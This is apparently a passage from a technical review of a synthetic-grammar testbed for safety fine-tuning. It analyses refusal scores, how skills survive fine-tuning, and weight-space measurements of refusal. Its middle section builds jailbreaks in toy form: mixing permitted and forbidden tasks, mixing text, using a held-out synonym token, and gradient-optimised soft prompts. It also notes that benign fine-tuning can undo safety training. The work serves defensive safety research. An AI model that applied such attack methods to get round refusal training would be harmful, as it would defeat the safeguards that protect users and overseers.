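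The null token is not in the text vocabulary, so a token in an answer can match the null target or the relabelled target, but not both. If each model had written one answer per unsafe instruction, the two scores could add up to at most 100%, but they exceed that in all six rows. For example, a model trained with SSFT at the small rate cannot have refused every unsafe instruction in full and also answered 72.8% of the same tokens correctly.

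One possible explanation is that the scores come from teacher forcing, where the network predicts each token from the correct earlier tokens rather than from those it generated itself. The null score would then measure what the network predicts after a row of null tokens, and the other score what it predicts after the opening of a real answer, so a network could do well on both.

The numbers are compatible with this. The prediction at the first position of the answer is the same in both tests, because there are no earlier answer tokens to supply. With answers of 15 to 25 tokens, a model that always begins with a null token could still reach about 95% on the full answer, well above 72.8%. The ranking of the methods is also compatible. SSFT never trains the network on an unsafe instruction followed by the opening of its real answer, so it doesn't directly affect what the network does after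 that opening. DPO and unlearning do train on such sequences, because they use the real answer as the rejected one.

The two scores may also come from different inputs. Jain and colleagues specify that the null score uses unsafe samples from the same distribution as safety fine-tuning, but they are less explicit about which samples the full-answer score uses. If these included text from the three grammars that had no refusal training, a high full-answer score would be unsurprising.

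The paper does not say how the answers were produced, so the overlap remains unexplained. Jain and colleagues have released their code, and anyone who trains a model with it could resolve this by letting the model generate a few hundred answers freely. Until then, it would be wrong to read 72.8% as the share of unsafe requests that the model carries out. The attack success rates in the same table use the same score, so the same doubt applies to them.

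If teacher forcing is the explanation, the score is still useful because it measures how easily a refusal fails once a real answer has begun. Li and colleagues tested the same weakness in MedSafetyWorld by supplying the opening of the model's answer.

The table also shows that the full-answer score on unsafe instructions falls for every method at a higher learning rate. Only the SSFT rows isolate the effect of the learning rate, and they suggest that raising it makes refusal more thorough. For unlearning and DPO, Jain and colleagues also raised γ, and either change could have lowered the score.

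### What fine-tuning leaves intact

A model that outputs null tokens may have lost the ability to relabel unsafe text, or it may still have the ability but not use it. Jain and colleagues examined this distinction in their 2023 study of fine-tuning. They found a wrapper, but they also considered whether fine-tuning might delete a skill or strengthen a different one that takes its place.

To tell these apart, they needed a definition of skill that did not depend on the final output. They say a network has a capability if, for every input in a stated domain, a linear readout from at least one of its layers gives the correct result. The definition includes a domain because a real skill can have limits, as with an 8-bit adder, which can add only numbers that fit into eight bits. Under this definition, a network that outputs only null tokens can still have the capability to relabel.

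The study used two kinds of network. The researchers made the first kind by writing a small program and converting it into transformer weights with a tool called Tracr, so they knew exactly which skill the network had and how it worked. They made the second kind by training minGPT on grammar-generated strings with five families of counting or indexing tasks. These trained networks were less transparent, but the researchers could vary how common a task had been in pre-training, as in the experiment with the letters a and b.

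After fine-tuning, the researchers tested in several ways whether the network retained its old skill. When they deleted a few weights or neurons, the network could start performing its pre-training task again and lose the new one. A linear probe, a simple readout trained on the network's internal states, could still recover the answers the original network would have given. When they trained the network further on a small part of the pre-training data, the old skill came back "after only a few gradient steps". It returned similarly quickly in language models trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple short stories.

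The speed of the return is good evidence against deletion, because a network that had lost a skill would have to relearn it from many examples. The researchers point out that it also means a developer who fine-tunes a safe model for an unrelated purpose may accidentally remove its safety training. The later results from MedSafetyWorld are consistent with this, since further training on harmless questions brought back harmful answers.

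The conclusion applies to gentle fine-tuning, since Jain and colleagues limited the 2023 study to learning rates one to three orders of magnitude below the pre-training average. Longer or more forceful training might damage a skill more. In the 2024 testbed, unlearning at the medium rate reduced the full-answer score on unsafe instructions to 5%, but that score alone cannot show whether the skill was gone or only better hidden. A linear probe for the relabelled answer, or a count of the steps the model needs to recover it, would help distinguish these two possibilities.

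### The order in which a model learns its tasks

The 2024 testbed draws its task tokens at random, so the network is trained on the tasks it will later refuse alongside those it will keep performing. Bruijns, Rubruck and colleagues (2026) found in *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* that such a mixture can make it harder to train a network to refuse one task without affecting the others.

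Their main experiment trains a network with two transformer blocks to copy either the first or the last symbol of a five-symbol string. The input shows four strings with their answers, and the network has to infer the task from these examples and apply it to a fifth string, since no token names the task. In the balanced schedule, both tasks are equally common throughout pre-training. The imbalanced schedule starts with 90% copy-last and 10% copy-first examples and shifts gradually to 50:50. Starting with mostly copy-first examples gave equivalent results.

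Bruijns and colleagues trained 100 networks on each schedule, starting each network from different random weights. All 100 networks trained on the imbalanced schedule learned to handle new sequences, but only 22 of those trained on the balanced schedule reached 90% accuracy on them. The rest stayed near 50%, the score of a network that copies the first or last symbol at random. They had apparently memorised the training sequences, since their performance on those kept improving.

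The researchers then fine-tuned the networks to output a refusal token for one of the two tasks. The other task made up 10% of the fine-tuning data so that the networks would not forget it. Networks from the imbalanced schedule learned to refuse the chosen task and rarely refused the other. Networks from the balanced schedule often refused both, especially early in fine-tuning. Of the balanced networks, the comparison included only the 22 that had learned both tasks, so poor learning does not explain the difference.

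A better explanation lies in how the networks carry out the tasks. To find out which parts each task needs, Bruijns and colleagues replaced the output of the second block's attention with its average value, which removes any information specific to the input, and measured the remaining accuracy:

| Pre-training schedule | Copy-first | Copy-last |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 51.9% | 42.9% |
| Imbalanced | 2.06% | 99.1% |

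The balanced networks depend on the same attention layer for both tasks. In the imbalanced networks, copy-first depends on that layer almost completely and copy-last hardly at all. Bruijns and colleagues copied internal states from a run on the refused task into a run on the other task, and found that refusal operates mainly through the components that carried out the tasks before fine-tuning. If both tasks share a component, a refusal attached to it will affect both. In the rare settings where balanced training produced separate pathways, the networks tended to refuse the wrong task less, so separation seems to matter more than the training schedule.

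The same paper extends the idea to an artificial language with a grammar and conditional rules, some of which take priority over others. The researchers trained networks on a mix of sentences that obeyed the rules and sentences that broke them, then fine-tuned the networks only on sentences that obeyed the rules. Networks that had seen mostly valid sentences early in pre-training followed the rules more reliably.

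Yet the 2024 models, which learned all their tasks together, answered safe instructions almost perfectly. The two studies may be consistent, because Bruijns and colleagues saw the most unwanted refusals early in fine-tuning, and a score taken after 10,000 steps would miss them. The imbalanced schedule would be difficult to apply to the 2024 language, because whether the model should refuse six of the tasks depends on the text. The two task tokens that are always unsafe would be easier to study. A researcher could introduce them late in pre-training and check whether the model makes fewer unwanted refusals in the first few hundred steps of safety fine-tuning.

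### Starting from an existing model

Both testbeds use networks trained from scratch. *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Das and colleagues, 2026) instead teaches artificial grammars to 18 existing open models with 0.5 to 13 billion parameters. It compares fine-tuning with in-context learning from example strings in the prompt.

The models received at most 1,024 training strings, compared with 51.2 million samples in the 2024 testbed. The grammars follow the layered design of Allen-Zhu and Li. One grammar uses the digits 1 to 9 as tokens, and nearly every expansion is a choice between two equally likely rules. Generating a string can involve 23 such choices, which gives it a probability of 0.5²³, or about one in 8.4 million. A model therefore cannot do well on new strings just by memorizing its training examples.

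Losses are not comparable between models with different vocabularies and training histories, so Ghosh and colleagues devised a test that does not depend on the absolute size of the loss. They altered valid strings by adding, deleting or replacing tokens at random positions, and used a parser to confirm that the results broke the grammar. The model's score is the probability that it assigns a lower loss to a randomly chosen valid string than to a randomly chosen invalid one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The test would also be useful in a safety testbed, where correct answers do not prove that the network has learned the grammar.

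Models of all sizes learned the languages about equally well with fine-tuning, and the choice of tokens made little difference. In-context learning generally did worse than fine-tuning on strings from the training language. Its performance also varied widely between models, improved with model size and depended on the choice of tokens. The two methods performed equally well on other languages, but only when those languages were close to the training language.

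These results suggest that a researcher could build a testbed on a much larger model with modest resources, and fine-tuning looks like the safer way to teach it the language. However, the study did not involve instructions or refusals, and an existing chat model may already refuse some requests for reasons the researcher cannot trace. Starting from a base model, which has had no safety training, would avoid part of this problem. The researcher would still write all the safety data and know exactly what they left out, but would know little about the rest of the model's training.

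## Constructing jailbreaks and adversarial inputs inside the testbed

Jain and colleagues attack their safety-trained models by changing how a program samples the task tokens or the text of an instruction. They model two of the resulting jailbreaks, JB-CO-Task and JB-CO-Text, on competing objectives and the third, JB-MisGen, on mismatched generalization. They also use an optimised attack that appends artificial vectors to the input and requires access to the model's weights.

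With a few additions, the toy language can illustrate the jailbreaks. Let F and G be text-dependent tasks, like "design", and let the text "p s r p" come from an unsafe-dominant node. The instruction "F G" is then unsafe, and a safety-trained model should refuse it.

### A permitted task and a forbidden one

JB-CO-Task combines two task tokens, one that is safe with the given text and one that is unsafe with it. It represents a request for two things about the same object, such as the history of a bomb and its design.

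In the toy language, let H be an always-safe task token that swaps r and s. Given "F H" and the text "p s r p", F produces "q p s q", and H turns that into "q p r q". The attack succeeds if the model outputs "q p r q".

Because the answer is a single string, the model cannot do the harmless half and decline the rest, as a chatbot could. The string also reveals the forbidden result, since anyone who knows H can swap r and s back to recover "q p s q", the output of F alone. That is a good reason to want a refusal, but the safety fine-tuning data contains no refusals of mixed pairs.

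### Text from both kinds of node

In JB-CO-Text, both task tokens are text-dependent, and the attack is in the text. A program generates the text from the lowest common ancestor of the safe-dominant and unsafe-dominant nodes, so it can contain material from both groups. The tasks are safe with one part of the text and unsafe with the other. An equivalent request in English would have one verb and two objects, such as "design a cycle and a bomb."

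Suppose a symbol C in the toy language expands to A B. A is a safe-dominant node that produces "q r r s", and B is an unsafe-dominant node that produces "p s r p", so C produces "q r r s p s r p". Text from a higher node is longer than usual, so suppose the program cuts out the middle four tokens, "r s p s", two from A and two from B, to restore the normal length. The full answer to "F G" is now "s q p q".

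A designer has to make sure that each sample contains both groups. If the cut had produced "q r r s", the instruction would have been an ordinary safe one, and the full answer would have been correct. In a larger grammar, the common ancestor may also expand into nodes of only one group. Safe samples included by mistake would inflate the attack's success rate.

### A second name for a forbidden task

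JB-MisGen uses the two task tokens that Jain and colleagues kept out of safety fine-tuning. Each stands for the same relabelling as one of the ten familiar task tokens, so the model has learned these tasks under two names, but safety fine-tuning covered only one name for each. A program builds the attack by putting a held-out token into an unsafe instruction. This imitates a harmful request in a language that the model understands but is missing from the safety data.

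The attack replaces F with K, a toy task token that does exactly what F does but is left out of safety fine-tuning. On the text "p s r p", both "F G" and "K G" have the answer "p q s p". The attack succeeds if the model refuses "F G" but answers "K G".

Jain and colleagues had already tried this idea in their 2023 study of fine-tuning. They used several tokens to specify the same counting task, fine-tuned the model with only one of them, and then used the others to emulate a jailbreak.

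JB-MisGen has the cleanest control of the three jailbreaks. The attack and the refused instruction differ in one token and have the same correct answer, so task difficulty cannot explain a difference in the model's response.

The choice of text still matters. For some of the analyses in their appendix, Jain and colleagues build JB-MisGen samples from unsafe instructions with safe-dominant text. With such text, an instruction is unsafe only if it contains two always-unsafe task tokens, and the attack replaces one of them. The resulting sample has one always-unsafe task token, one unfamiliar token, and text that safety fine-tuning mostly paired with full answers. If the samples behind the success rates were built the same way, the text may have contributed to the attack's success. Unsafe-dominant text would make a harder test, because safety fine-tuning mostly paired it with refusals.

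### Soft prompts

The fourth attack adds one to ten soft prompts after the text. Each is a vector of 192 numbers, the size this network uses to represent a token, but it need not match any token in the vocabulary. The attacker can therefore adjust 192 to 1,920 numbers.

For an unsafe input x with the relabelled answer y⁻, the attacker appends vectors δ₁, …, δₖ, called soft prompts, to x and chooses them to minimize the loss ℓ(y⁻). The attacker computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the vectors, moves them a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this ten times. Jain and colleagues limit the L2 norm of the soft prompts to less than 1.

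Soft prompts correspond to the optimised strings of gibberish that researchers use against real models, but they are easier to find. They are vectors, which gradient descent can change by any small amount, whereas tokens are discrete, so an attacker has to search through combinations of them. But a user at a chat window could not enter these vectors.

The main advantage of soft prompts in a testbed is their adjustable strength. Jain and colleagues treat one vector as the weakest attack and ten as the strongest, which gives them ten levels at which to examine the model. Their table of success rates covers only the three jailbreaks. The search for a soft prompt is also short, at ten gradient steps, so a longer search might still break a model that withstood the attack.

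### How often the jailbreaks succeed

The scores below are again the percentage of answer tokens that match the full relabelled answer. The column for plain unsafe instructions repeats the earlier scores as a baseline.

| Method | Learning rate | Plain unsafe | JB-CO-Task | JB-CO-Text | JB-MisGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearning | medium | 5.0 | 27.1 | 98.3 | 98.5 |
| Unlearning | small | 31.2 | 51.2 | 95.2 | 92.3 |
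| DPO | medium | 11.8 | 31.5 | 97.2 | 96.1 |
| DPO | small | 40.7 | 56.1 | 93.5 | 93.6 |
| SSFT | medium | 51.6 | 88.1 | 100 | 100 |
| SSFT | small | 72.8 | 92.5 | 100 | 100 |

JB-CO-Task raises the score by 15 to 22 points in five of the six models and by 36.5 points in the sixth, SSFT at the medium rate. Much of the difference between the methods is present without the attack. At the small rate, for example, SSFT scores 36.4 points higher than DPO on JB-CO-Task, but it also scores 32.1 points higher on plain unsafe instructions.

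Comparing point increases is a little unfair to DPO and unlearning, because SSFT starts so close to the maximum that its score could rise by only 27.2 points at the small rate. JB-CO-Task closes 72% to 75% of the remaining distance to 100% for SSFT, but only 22% to 29% for DPO and unlearning. DPO and unlearning therefore resist this attack much better, and the baseline explains only part of their advantage.

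That advantage almost disappears on the two stronger attacks. SSFT scores 100% on both, and the other methods score only 1.5 to 7.7 points lower. Jain and colleagues conclude that jailbreaks are harder to craft against DPO and unlearning than against SSFT. Their results support this well for JB-CO-Task, but only weakly for JB-CO-Text and JB-MisGen. Because each setting has one model, differences of two or three points may also be due to chance in training.

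For DPO and unlearning, the medium learning rate gives lower scores than the small one on plain unsafe instructions and JB-CO-Task, but its scores are 2.5 to 6.2 points higher on the two stronger attacks. Training at the higher rate apparently made refusal more thorough on familiar inputs without extending it to unfamiliar ones. The larger γ used with the medium rate may also contribute.

If these scores come from teacher forcing, a model that began every answer with a null token could still reach about 95%. SSFT's 100% on the stronger attacks rules this out. The scores of 96% to 98.5% at the medium rate mean that at least some answers begin correctly, but the scores of 92% to 95% at the small rate don't show whether any do.

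### Competing objectives or unfamiliar inputs?

Jain and colleagues present JB-CO-Task and JB-CO-Text as examples of competing objectives. But safety fine-tuning contains no mixed inputs, so these attacks also fit the description of mismatched generalization.

Wei and colleagues define competing objectives as a conflict between refusing a request and what earlier training taught the model to do. One of their attacks tells the model to begin its answer with a cheerful, compliant opening. Instruction tuning discourages the model from refusing to write the opening, and pre-training discourages it from refusing afterward, because such an opening rarely precedes a refusal in ordinary text.

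JB-CO-Task adds no comparable pressure. During instruction tuning, the model learned to answer every pair of task tokens, including those it would later be trained to refuse, so it was trained to answer "F G" as much as "F H". Safety fine-tuning then taught it to refuse "F G" but did not cover "F H". Wei and colleagues call the result of this kind of gap in the safety data mismatched generalization.

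JB-CO-Text is an even clearer case. Its inputs combine text from different third-level nodes. The model has probably seen a lot of such text in pre-training and instruction tuning, because the random windows of text used there can easily include parts from different nodes. Safety fine-tuning includes none, since all the text in a sample comes from a single third-level node.

The taxonomy is compatible with this reading, since Wei and colleagues list "distractor" prompts, which contain many unrelated requests in a row, under mismatched generalization. JB-CO-Task also places a harmless request next to a forbidden one, although it contains only two requests.

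The success rates also suggest that the labels do not describe the causes, because the two attacks based on competing objectives score differently. For each model, JB-CO-Text and JB-MisGen score within three points of each other, while JB-CO-Task scores lower than both, by 7.5 points for SSFT at the small rate and by about 71 points for unlearning at the medium rate. JB-CO-Task may score lower because its task tokens and text are all familiar from safety fine-tuning, and only the combination is new.

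Still, some of the mixed inputs contain a real conflict. Under the labelling rule, an always-safe task token appears in safety fine-tuning only in instructions the model should answer, and an always-unsafe one only in instructions it should refuse. An instruction with one of each therefore combines two perfectly reliable signals for opposite responses. Other mixed pairs combine one such signal with a text-dependent task. Scoring these groups separately would show whether the conflict makes a difference. But both signals come from safety fine-tuning, so this is a weaker kind of competition than one between safety and the objectives of earlier training stages.

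The labelling rule treats mixed instructions as neither safe nor unsafe, but Jain and colleagues count a full answer to one as a successful attack. This is sensible, since most people would want a chatbot to refuse a request that is half harmful. However, the model could not have learned to refuse mixed instructions from its data, because "refuse if both tasks are unsafe" and "refuse if at least one is unsafe" fit all the examples it saw equally well.

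JB-MisGen has no such ambiguity, because the held-out token performs the same operation as a forbidden one. A model that based its refusals on the operation would refuse both.

### Separating the two causes

Wei and colleagues trace competing objectives to what the training optimises, and predict that neither more data nor a larger model would remove the problem. If a mixed input still succeeds after safety fine-tuning has covered inputs of that kind, a gap in the data can't be the explanation. An experiment to separate the two causes should therefore vary whether the tasks conflict independently of whether safety fine-tuning covers the pair.

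| | Both tasks forbidden | One permitted, one forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| **Pair included in safety fine-tuning** | Ordinary refusal (the baseline) | Conflict without unfamiliarity |
| **Pair held out of safety fine-tuning** | Unfamiliarity without conflict | Both at once (the present JB-CO-Task) |

The researcher would label the mixed pairs in the top row with null tokens, so that the rule for refusing them is set in the training data rather than stipulated afterwards. For the bottom left cell, they would hold out a few pairs of forbidden tasks from training but keep each task token in other pairs, so that only the combination is new. Testing all four cells on new text would prevent the model from relying on memorised strings.

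If the model answers held-out pairs of forbidden tasks as often as held-out mixed pairs, unfamiliarity alone can explain the attack. This could easily happen if the model has memorised each pair of tasks separately. If it refuses the forbidden pairs but answers the mixed ones, the permitted task helps the attack succeed. If it still answers mixed pairs that safety fine-tuning covered, the conflict matters even without a gap in the data.

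Labelled mixed pairs would show whether a permitted task makes refusal harder to learn, but they would not reproduce the conflict with earlier training that Wei and colleagues describe. A designer could add it with a format token that tells the model to begin its answer with a special marker. During instruction tuning, a real answer would always follow the marker. Safety fine-tuning would include the format token in both safe and unsafe instructions, with null tokens as the correct response to the unsafe ones. The designer could then train several models that differ only in how often the marker appeared during instruction tuning. If the models that saw the marker more often give more unsafe answers, the earlier objective is competing with the later one.

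Wei and colleagues ran a small control of a similar kind on commercial models. When they replaced the compliant opening in their attack with a neutral greeting, its success rate on GPT-4 fell from 22% to 6% of the 32 prompts. Both versions require an unusual opening, so unfamiliarity alone doesn't easily explain the drop. However, the drop is only about five prompts, and Claude v1.3 resisted both versions.

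### Grammar that contains mistakes

In other work on artificial grammars, robustness means coping with errors in the input. Allen-Zhu and Li tested this by damaging the beginning of a valid string and asking a model to complete it. Each of the first 50 tokens had a 15% chance of being replaced with a random one. A completion counted as correct only if it formed a valid string with the original, undamaged beginning, so the model had to work out the intended structure despite the errors.

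Models trained only on valid strings succeeded in about 30% of cases. Allen-Zhu and Li then introduced errors into the training data in three ways:

| Errors in the training strings | Accuracy on damaged beginnings |
|---|---|
| None | about 30% |
| Each token becomes a random token with probability 15% | about 79% |
| Each non-terminal just above the tokens becomes a random one from its level with probability 10% | about 82% |
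| Each non-terminal just above the tokens becomes a fixed substitute with probability 5% | about 60% |

Putting only a tenth of the training strings through this process helped about as much as putting all of them through it. Models trained on random changes to the non-terminals did slightly better than those trained on random changes to single tokens, even though the test damaged single tokens. The models had therefore learned more than how to undo one kind of damage.

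These accuracies depend on the temperature, a setting that controls how strongly the model favours the most probable next token. At low temperatures, even models trained entirely on damaged strings completed the damaged beginnings well. At temperature 1, which reproduces the model's learned probabilities, they made more mistakes when continuing a damaged beginning, but their continuations of correct beginnings were mostly correct. When given no beginning, they produced faulty strings about as often as such strings occurred in training. Allen-Zhu and Li call this a "mode switch" and suggest that further instruction tuning may be needed to keep a model in its correct mode at high temperatures.

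Allen-Zhu and Li's experiment has no attacker and no refusal, and its criterion for success is almost the reverse of a safety testbed's. They want the model to recover from damaged input and continue. The same ability may help a model carry out a garbled, unsafe request that it should refuse. A model trained only on clean text may appear safer only because it cannot follow the request, just as GPT-3.5 Turbo resisted some encoded prompts that it could not read.

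The 2024 testbed could measure this effect. A program could generate unsafe instructions, replace a growing share of their text tokens at random, and record how often the model outputs null tokens or the full answer. The correct label would still be known, because the program chooses the safe-dominant or unsafe-dominant node before it damages the text. Safe instructions with equally damaged text would serve as a control. If the model still answers the damaged safe instructions correctly but stops refusing the unsafe ones, its ability to follow instructions has generalised further than its refusal.

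A possible remedy is to damage some of the unsafe samples in safety fine-tuning while keeping their null-token labels. Allen-Zhu and Li's results suggest that damaging a tenth of the samples might be enough. However, their models were trained on data with errors throughout pre-training, and damaging samples only during the much shorter safety fine-tuning stage may not have the same effect.

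## Measuring how the trained model refuses

Success rates measure how often refusal fails, but they give little information about how the network produces a refusal. To study this, Jain and colleagues compared their models before and after safety fine-tuning on ordinary safe and unsafe instructions. They examined the network's internal vectors, the change in its weights and its sensitivity to small changes in the input, and then altered the weights. They repeated the measurements on the attacks to explain why the attacks succeed.

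Most of the measurements concern the first MLP layer of a block, which expands 192 numbers to 768. Before safety fine-tuning, this layer multiplies its input vector a by a weight matrix W, so its output before GELU is Wa. Safety fine-tuning adds the safety update ΔW to the weights, which changes this output to Wa + ΔWa. Any new behaviour that starts in this layer must come from ΔWa.

### Separate clusters for safe and unsafe inputs

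If the network treats safe and unsafe instructions differently, its internal vectors, or activations, should form two groups. Let h(x) be the activation after GELU for an input x, averaged over the first q positions that predict answer tokens. Let μ_S be the mean of h(x) over many safe inputs and μ_U the mean over many unsafe ones. Jain and colleagues then compute

τ(x) = ‖h(x) − μ_U‖ − ‖h(x) − μ_S‖,

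where the bars stand for ordinary straight-line distance. A positive τ means that the activation lies closer to the safe mean, and a negative τ that it lies closer to the unsafe mean. (The printed formula for h divides a sum of q terms by q − 1. This must be a slip, since q = 1, a value the researchers use, would mean dividing by zero.)

In two dimensions, suppose the unsafe mean is at (0, 0), the safe mean is at (4, 3) and an activation is at (4, 0). The activation is 4 from the unsafe mean and 3 from the safe mean, so τ = 4 − 3 = 1, slightly on the safe side. The means are 5 apart, so τ always lies between −5 and 5.

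After safety fine-tuning, the average τ differed clearly between safe and unsafe inputs, especially in the deeper layers. The gap was larger for DPO and unlearning than for SSFT, and larger for DPO at the medium learning rate than at the small one. Because τ is a distance, it would also grow if all activations became longer. The researchers therefore also computed the Fisher criterion, the variation between the clusters divided by the variation within them, and it rose too. K-means, which groups points without seeing their labels, also recovered the safe and unsafe groups in the later layers.

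The two clusters also have different shapes. For each group, Jain and colleagues computed a covariance matrix, which describes how far the activations spread in each direction around their mean. In the sixth block of the model trained with DPO at the medium learning rate, a single direction accounted for about 62% of the variance of the unsafe activations. For safe activations, the largest share was about 12%, still far above the 0.13% that each of the 768 directions would have if the spread were even. The unsafe cluster became elongated during training, while the safe cluster roughly kept its shape. The fifth block and the other two methods gave similar results.

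Some clustering in the last layers is almost unavoidable because these layers prepare the next token, which is the null token for every refused instruction but varies among safe ones. A network that refused by a quite different mechanism would probably also show clustered unsafe activations just before the output. The choice of q can also affect how the groups separate. With q = 1, only the position that predicts the first answer token is included. With a larger q, the activations also depend on the answer tokens already in the context. If these are null tokens in one group and relabelled text in the other, that difference alone would separate the groups.

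It is also unclear which property of an instruction determines the clusters. Jain and colleagues analysed safe-dominant and unsafe-dominant text separately, so a difference between the two kinds of text cannot explain the clusters. But within one kind of text, the task tokens alone determine the label, so the network could form the clusters just by recognising certain task tokens. A better test would keep a pair of text-dependent tasks fixed and change only the text. Using the same texts with always-safe pairs would then show how much of the separation comes from the text itself.

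### Singular value decomposition in a small example

The measurements of ΔW use singular value decomposition, which breaks a matrix into a sum of simple pieces. Each piece has an input direction v and an output direction u, both of length 1, and a strength σ, called the singular value. For an input a, the piece adds σ (v·a) u to the output, where the dot product v·a measures how far a extends along v.

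A layer with two inputs and three outputs is enough to show how this works. The table gives its original weights W and a small update ΔW.

| | W, first input | W, second input | ΔW, first input | ΔW, second input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First output | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second output | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Third output | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |

One piece of W turns the input direction (1, 0) into the output direction (1, 0, 0) with strength 3, and the other turns (0, 1) into (0, 1, 0) with strength 2. The third output is always zero, so the direction (0, 0, 1) spans the left null space of W.

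ΔW has a single piece, with input direction v = (0, 1), output direction u = (0, 0.6, 0.8) and strength 0.5. The part of u along the second output, which W could already produce, has length 0.6, and the part in the left null space has length 0.8. This 0.8 is also the sine of the angle between u and the plane of outputs that W can produce. The left null space contains 0.8² = 64% of u's squared length.

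In the measurements, the safety fine-tuning update adds an output that the old weights could not produce, one in their left null space. The abstract of the 2024 study uses only the term "null space", which might suggest that fine-tuning erases unsafe inputs, because the ordinary null space consists of the inputs that a matrix turns into zero.

### Where the update sends its output

Jain and colleagues computed this sine for the output directions of ΔW in the fifth and sixth blocks. Trained matrices rarely have singular values of exactly zero, so the researchers kept only the r strongest pieces of W, enough to account for 99% of the sum of its squared singular values. They treated everything outside the output directions of these pieces as the left null space. For the safety-trained models, the sines were very large and increased gradually between 100 and 10,000 steps of safety fine-tuning.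 The researchers concluded that ΔW and the old weights are nearly orthogonal.

But a random direction would also score highly. W takes only 192 inputs, so its outputs span at most 192 of the 768 dimensions, which leaves at least 576 for the left null space. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (Ponkshe, Shah et al., 2025) gives the expected overlap of two random subspaces as the larger of their dimensions divided by the dimension of the whole space. For a single direction and a 576-dimensional left null space, this is 576/768 = 0.75, so a random direction has on average three quarters of its squared length in the left null space. This corresponds to a sine of √0.75, or about 0.87.

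Random directions in 768 dimensions rarely stray far from this value. About 95% of them have a sine between 0.84 and 0.89. The chance level also rises if the 99% rule discards some pieces of W, because the left null space then has 768 − r dimensions:

| Pieces of W kept (r) | Expected share of squared length | Corresponding sine |
|---|---|---|
| 192 | 75% | 0.87 |
| 150 | 80% | 0.90 |
| 100 | 87% | 0.93 |

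With r = 100, a sine of 0.95 would be barely above chance, even though it is close to orthogonal. The absolute size of the result is therefore weak evidence that safety fine-tuning favors new output directions.

Better evidence comes from comparison with a control model that Jain and colleagues fine-tuned to follow instructions in the usual way, without null tokens. A much smaller part of its update lay in the left null space. The layer has the same shape in both models, so the dimension count cannot explain this gap. Refusal training therefore changes the weights differently from further training on the old tasks.

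Further training on old tasks is a weak control, though, because the instruction-tuned model already answered almost perfectly and had little left to learn. The safety-trained models had to learn a new response and a rule for when to give it. A fairer control would train the model to output a harmless new token for an equally large and complicated set of instructions. If an equally large part of its update lay in the left null space, that placement would be a sign of learning a new response, not of safety. This control would be almost identical to safety fine-tuning in the artificial language, because "unsafe" is only a label there.

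Altaf (2026), in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, shows how much the choice of control can matter. He measured how concentrated an update is by its stable rank, the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared value. A low stable rank means that a few directions dominate. In a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, fine-tuning on instructions gave a stable rank of 0.097 as a fraction of the maximum, compared with 0.436 for random noise. But training on Wikipedia text gave 0.093, and training on Python code gave 0.094. DPO gave 0.053 with real preference labels and 0.055 with half of them swapped at random. If noise had been the only control, the concentration would have looked like a sign of alignment training.

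Altaf also found two released checkpoints that apparently do not descend from one another. The difference between their weights had a stable rank of 0.077, almost the same as the 0.080 of the real fine-tuning update. These results concern the shape of an update, not its position relative to W, so they do not contradict the gap that Jain and colleagues found. They do show that an update can differ greatly from noise for reasons unrelated to alignment.

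The position may not be specific to safety either. *GCPO* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning for language models, reports that earlier studies found reinforcement-learning updates also lie mostly outside the strongest singular directions of the pretrained weights. In its own experiments, increasing the overlap with these directions lowered accuracy, and larger increases lowered it further. Any training that has to preserve existing skills might therefore avoid these directions, including safety fine-tuning, which has to preserve the answers to safe instructions.

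The second MLP layer could provide a stricter test of position. It reduces 768 numbers to 192, so if its matrix has full rank, it can produce every output direction and has no exact left null space. The 99% rule gives it an approximate one with 192 − r dimensions. For r = 180, a random direction would be expected to have 12/192, or about 6%, of its squared length in that space, which corresponds to a sine of about 0.25. As long as r is close to 192, a high sine would therefore be much harder to attribute to chance here than in the first layer. Jain and colleagues found that the update of this layer also falls mostly in the left null space.

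Their plots weight all output directions of ΔW equally, although a few may be far stronger than the rest. A single measure that could account for strength is the share of the sum of squared singular values of ΔW that lies in the left null space. Ponkshe and colleagues use a similar measure for other subspaces. In the small example, the sum is 0.3² + 0.4² = 0.25, of which 0.4² = 0.16 lies in the left null space, so the share is 64%. For the first MLP layer of the testbed, the share expected by chance would again be at least 75%.

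### Which inputs the update acts on

The output directions show what ΔW can add, and its input directions show when it adds anything. Jain and colleagues took the vector a that enters the layer at the last text token, where the network predicts the first answer token, and scaled it to length 1. For each of the 15 strongest pieces of ΔW, they computed

σᵢ (vᵢ · a),

which is the amount that piece i adds to the output. In the small example, the input (0, 1) gives 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, while the input (1, 0) gives 0 and passes through the layer as if nobody had changed the weights.

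In the sixth block of the testbed models, unsafe inputs gave large values on a few of the strongest pieces, while safe inputs gave values close to zero. The difference grew during training and was greater for stronger methods such as DPO and for the higher learning rate. Some of the layer's 768 neurons contributed much more than others. Each neuron has its own row of weights in ΔW, and the neurons whose rows aligned most closely with the strongest input direction responded most to unsafe inputs.

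The factor σᵢ is essential here. The layer's input has only 192 dimensions, and ΔW may well have some small effect along every direction. Every input would then lie inside the input space of ΔW, so testing whether an input lies inside it would be pointless.

Averages of these values can be misleading because σᵢ (vᵢ · a) can be positive or negative. If it were +0.5 for half of the safe inputs and −0.5 for the other half, the average would be zero even though ΔW acted on all of them. The length ‖ΔWa‖ avoids this problem because it is never negative. Jain and colleagues also examined this length, partly on individual randomly chosen samples, and found that it was larger for unsafe inputs. Plotting its distribution over all 1,000 test samples would show the result most clearly.

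The input and output directions together suggest how a refusal starts. For a safe instruction, ΔWa is close to zero, so the layer behaves as it did before. For an unsafe one, ΔWa adds a mostly new component, which later layers can use to produce the null token. This may also explain why one direction accounts for 62% of the unsafe variance. If a single piece of ΔW dominates, it adds σ (v · a) u to every unsafe activation. Because v · a varies between inputs, the added vectors differ in length, which stretches the cluster along u. This account is only approximate because GELU somewhat distorts the result.

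To see whether the effect persists through the network, Jain and colleagues compared the activations of the same inputs before and after safety fine-tuning. They stacked each group's new activations into a matrix, found its main directions and measured their angles to the space of the old activations. The angles were larger for unsafe inputs than for safe ones, and they grew with depth. They were also larger for the weaker directions than for the stronger ones, so the new activations of unsafe inputs still had much in common with the old ones, at least in their strongest directions.

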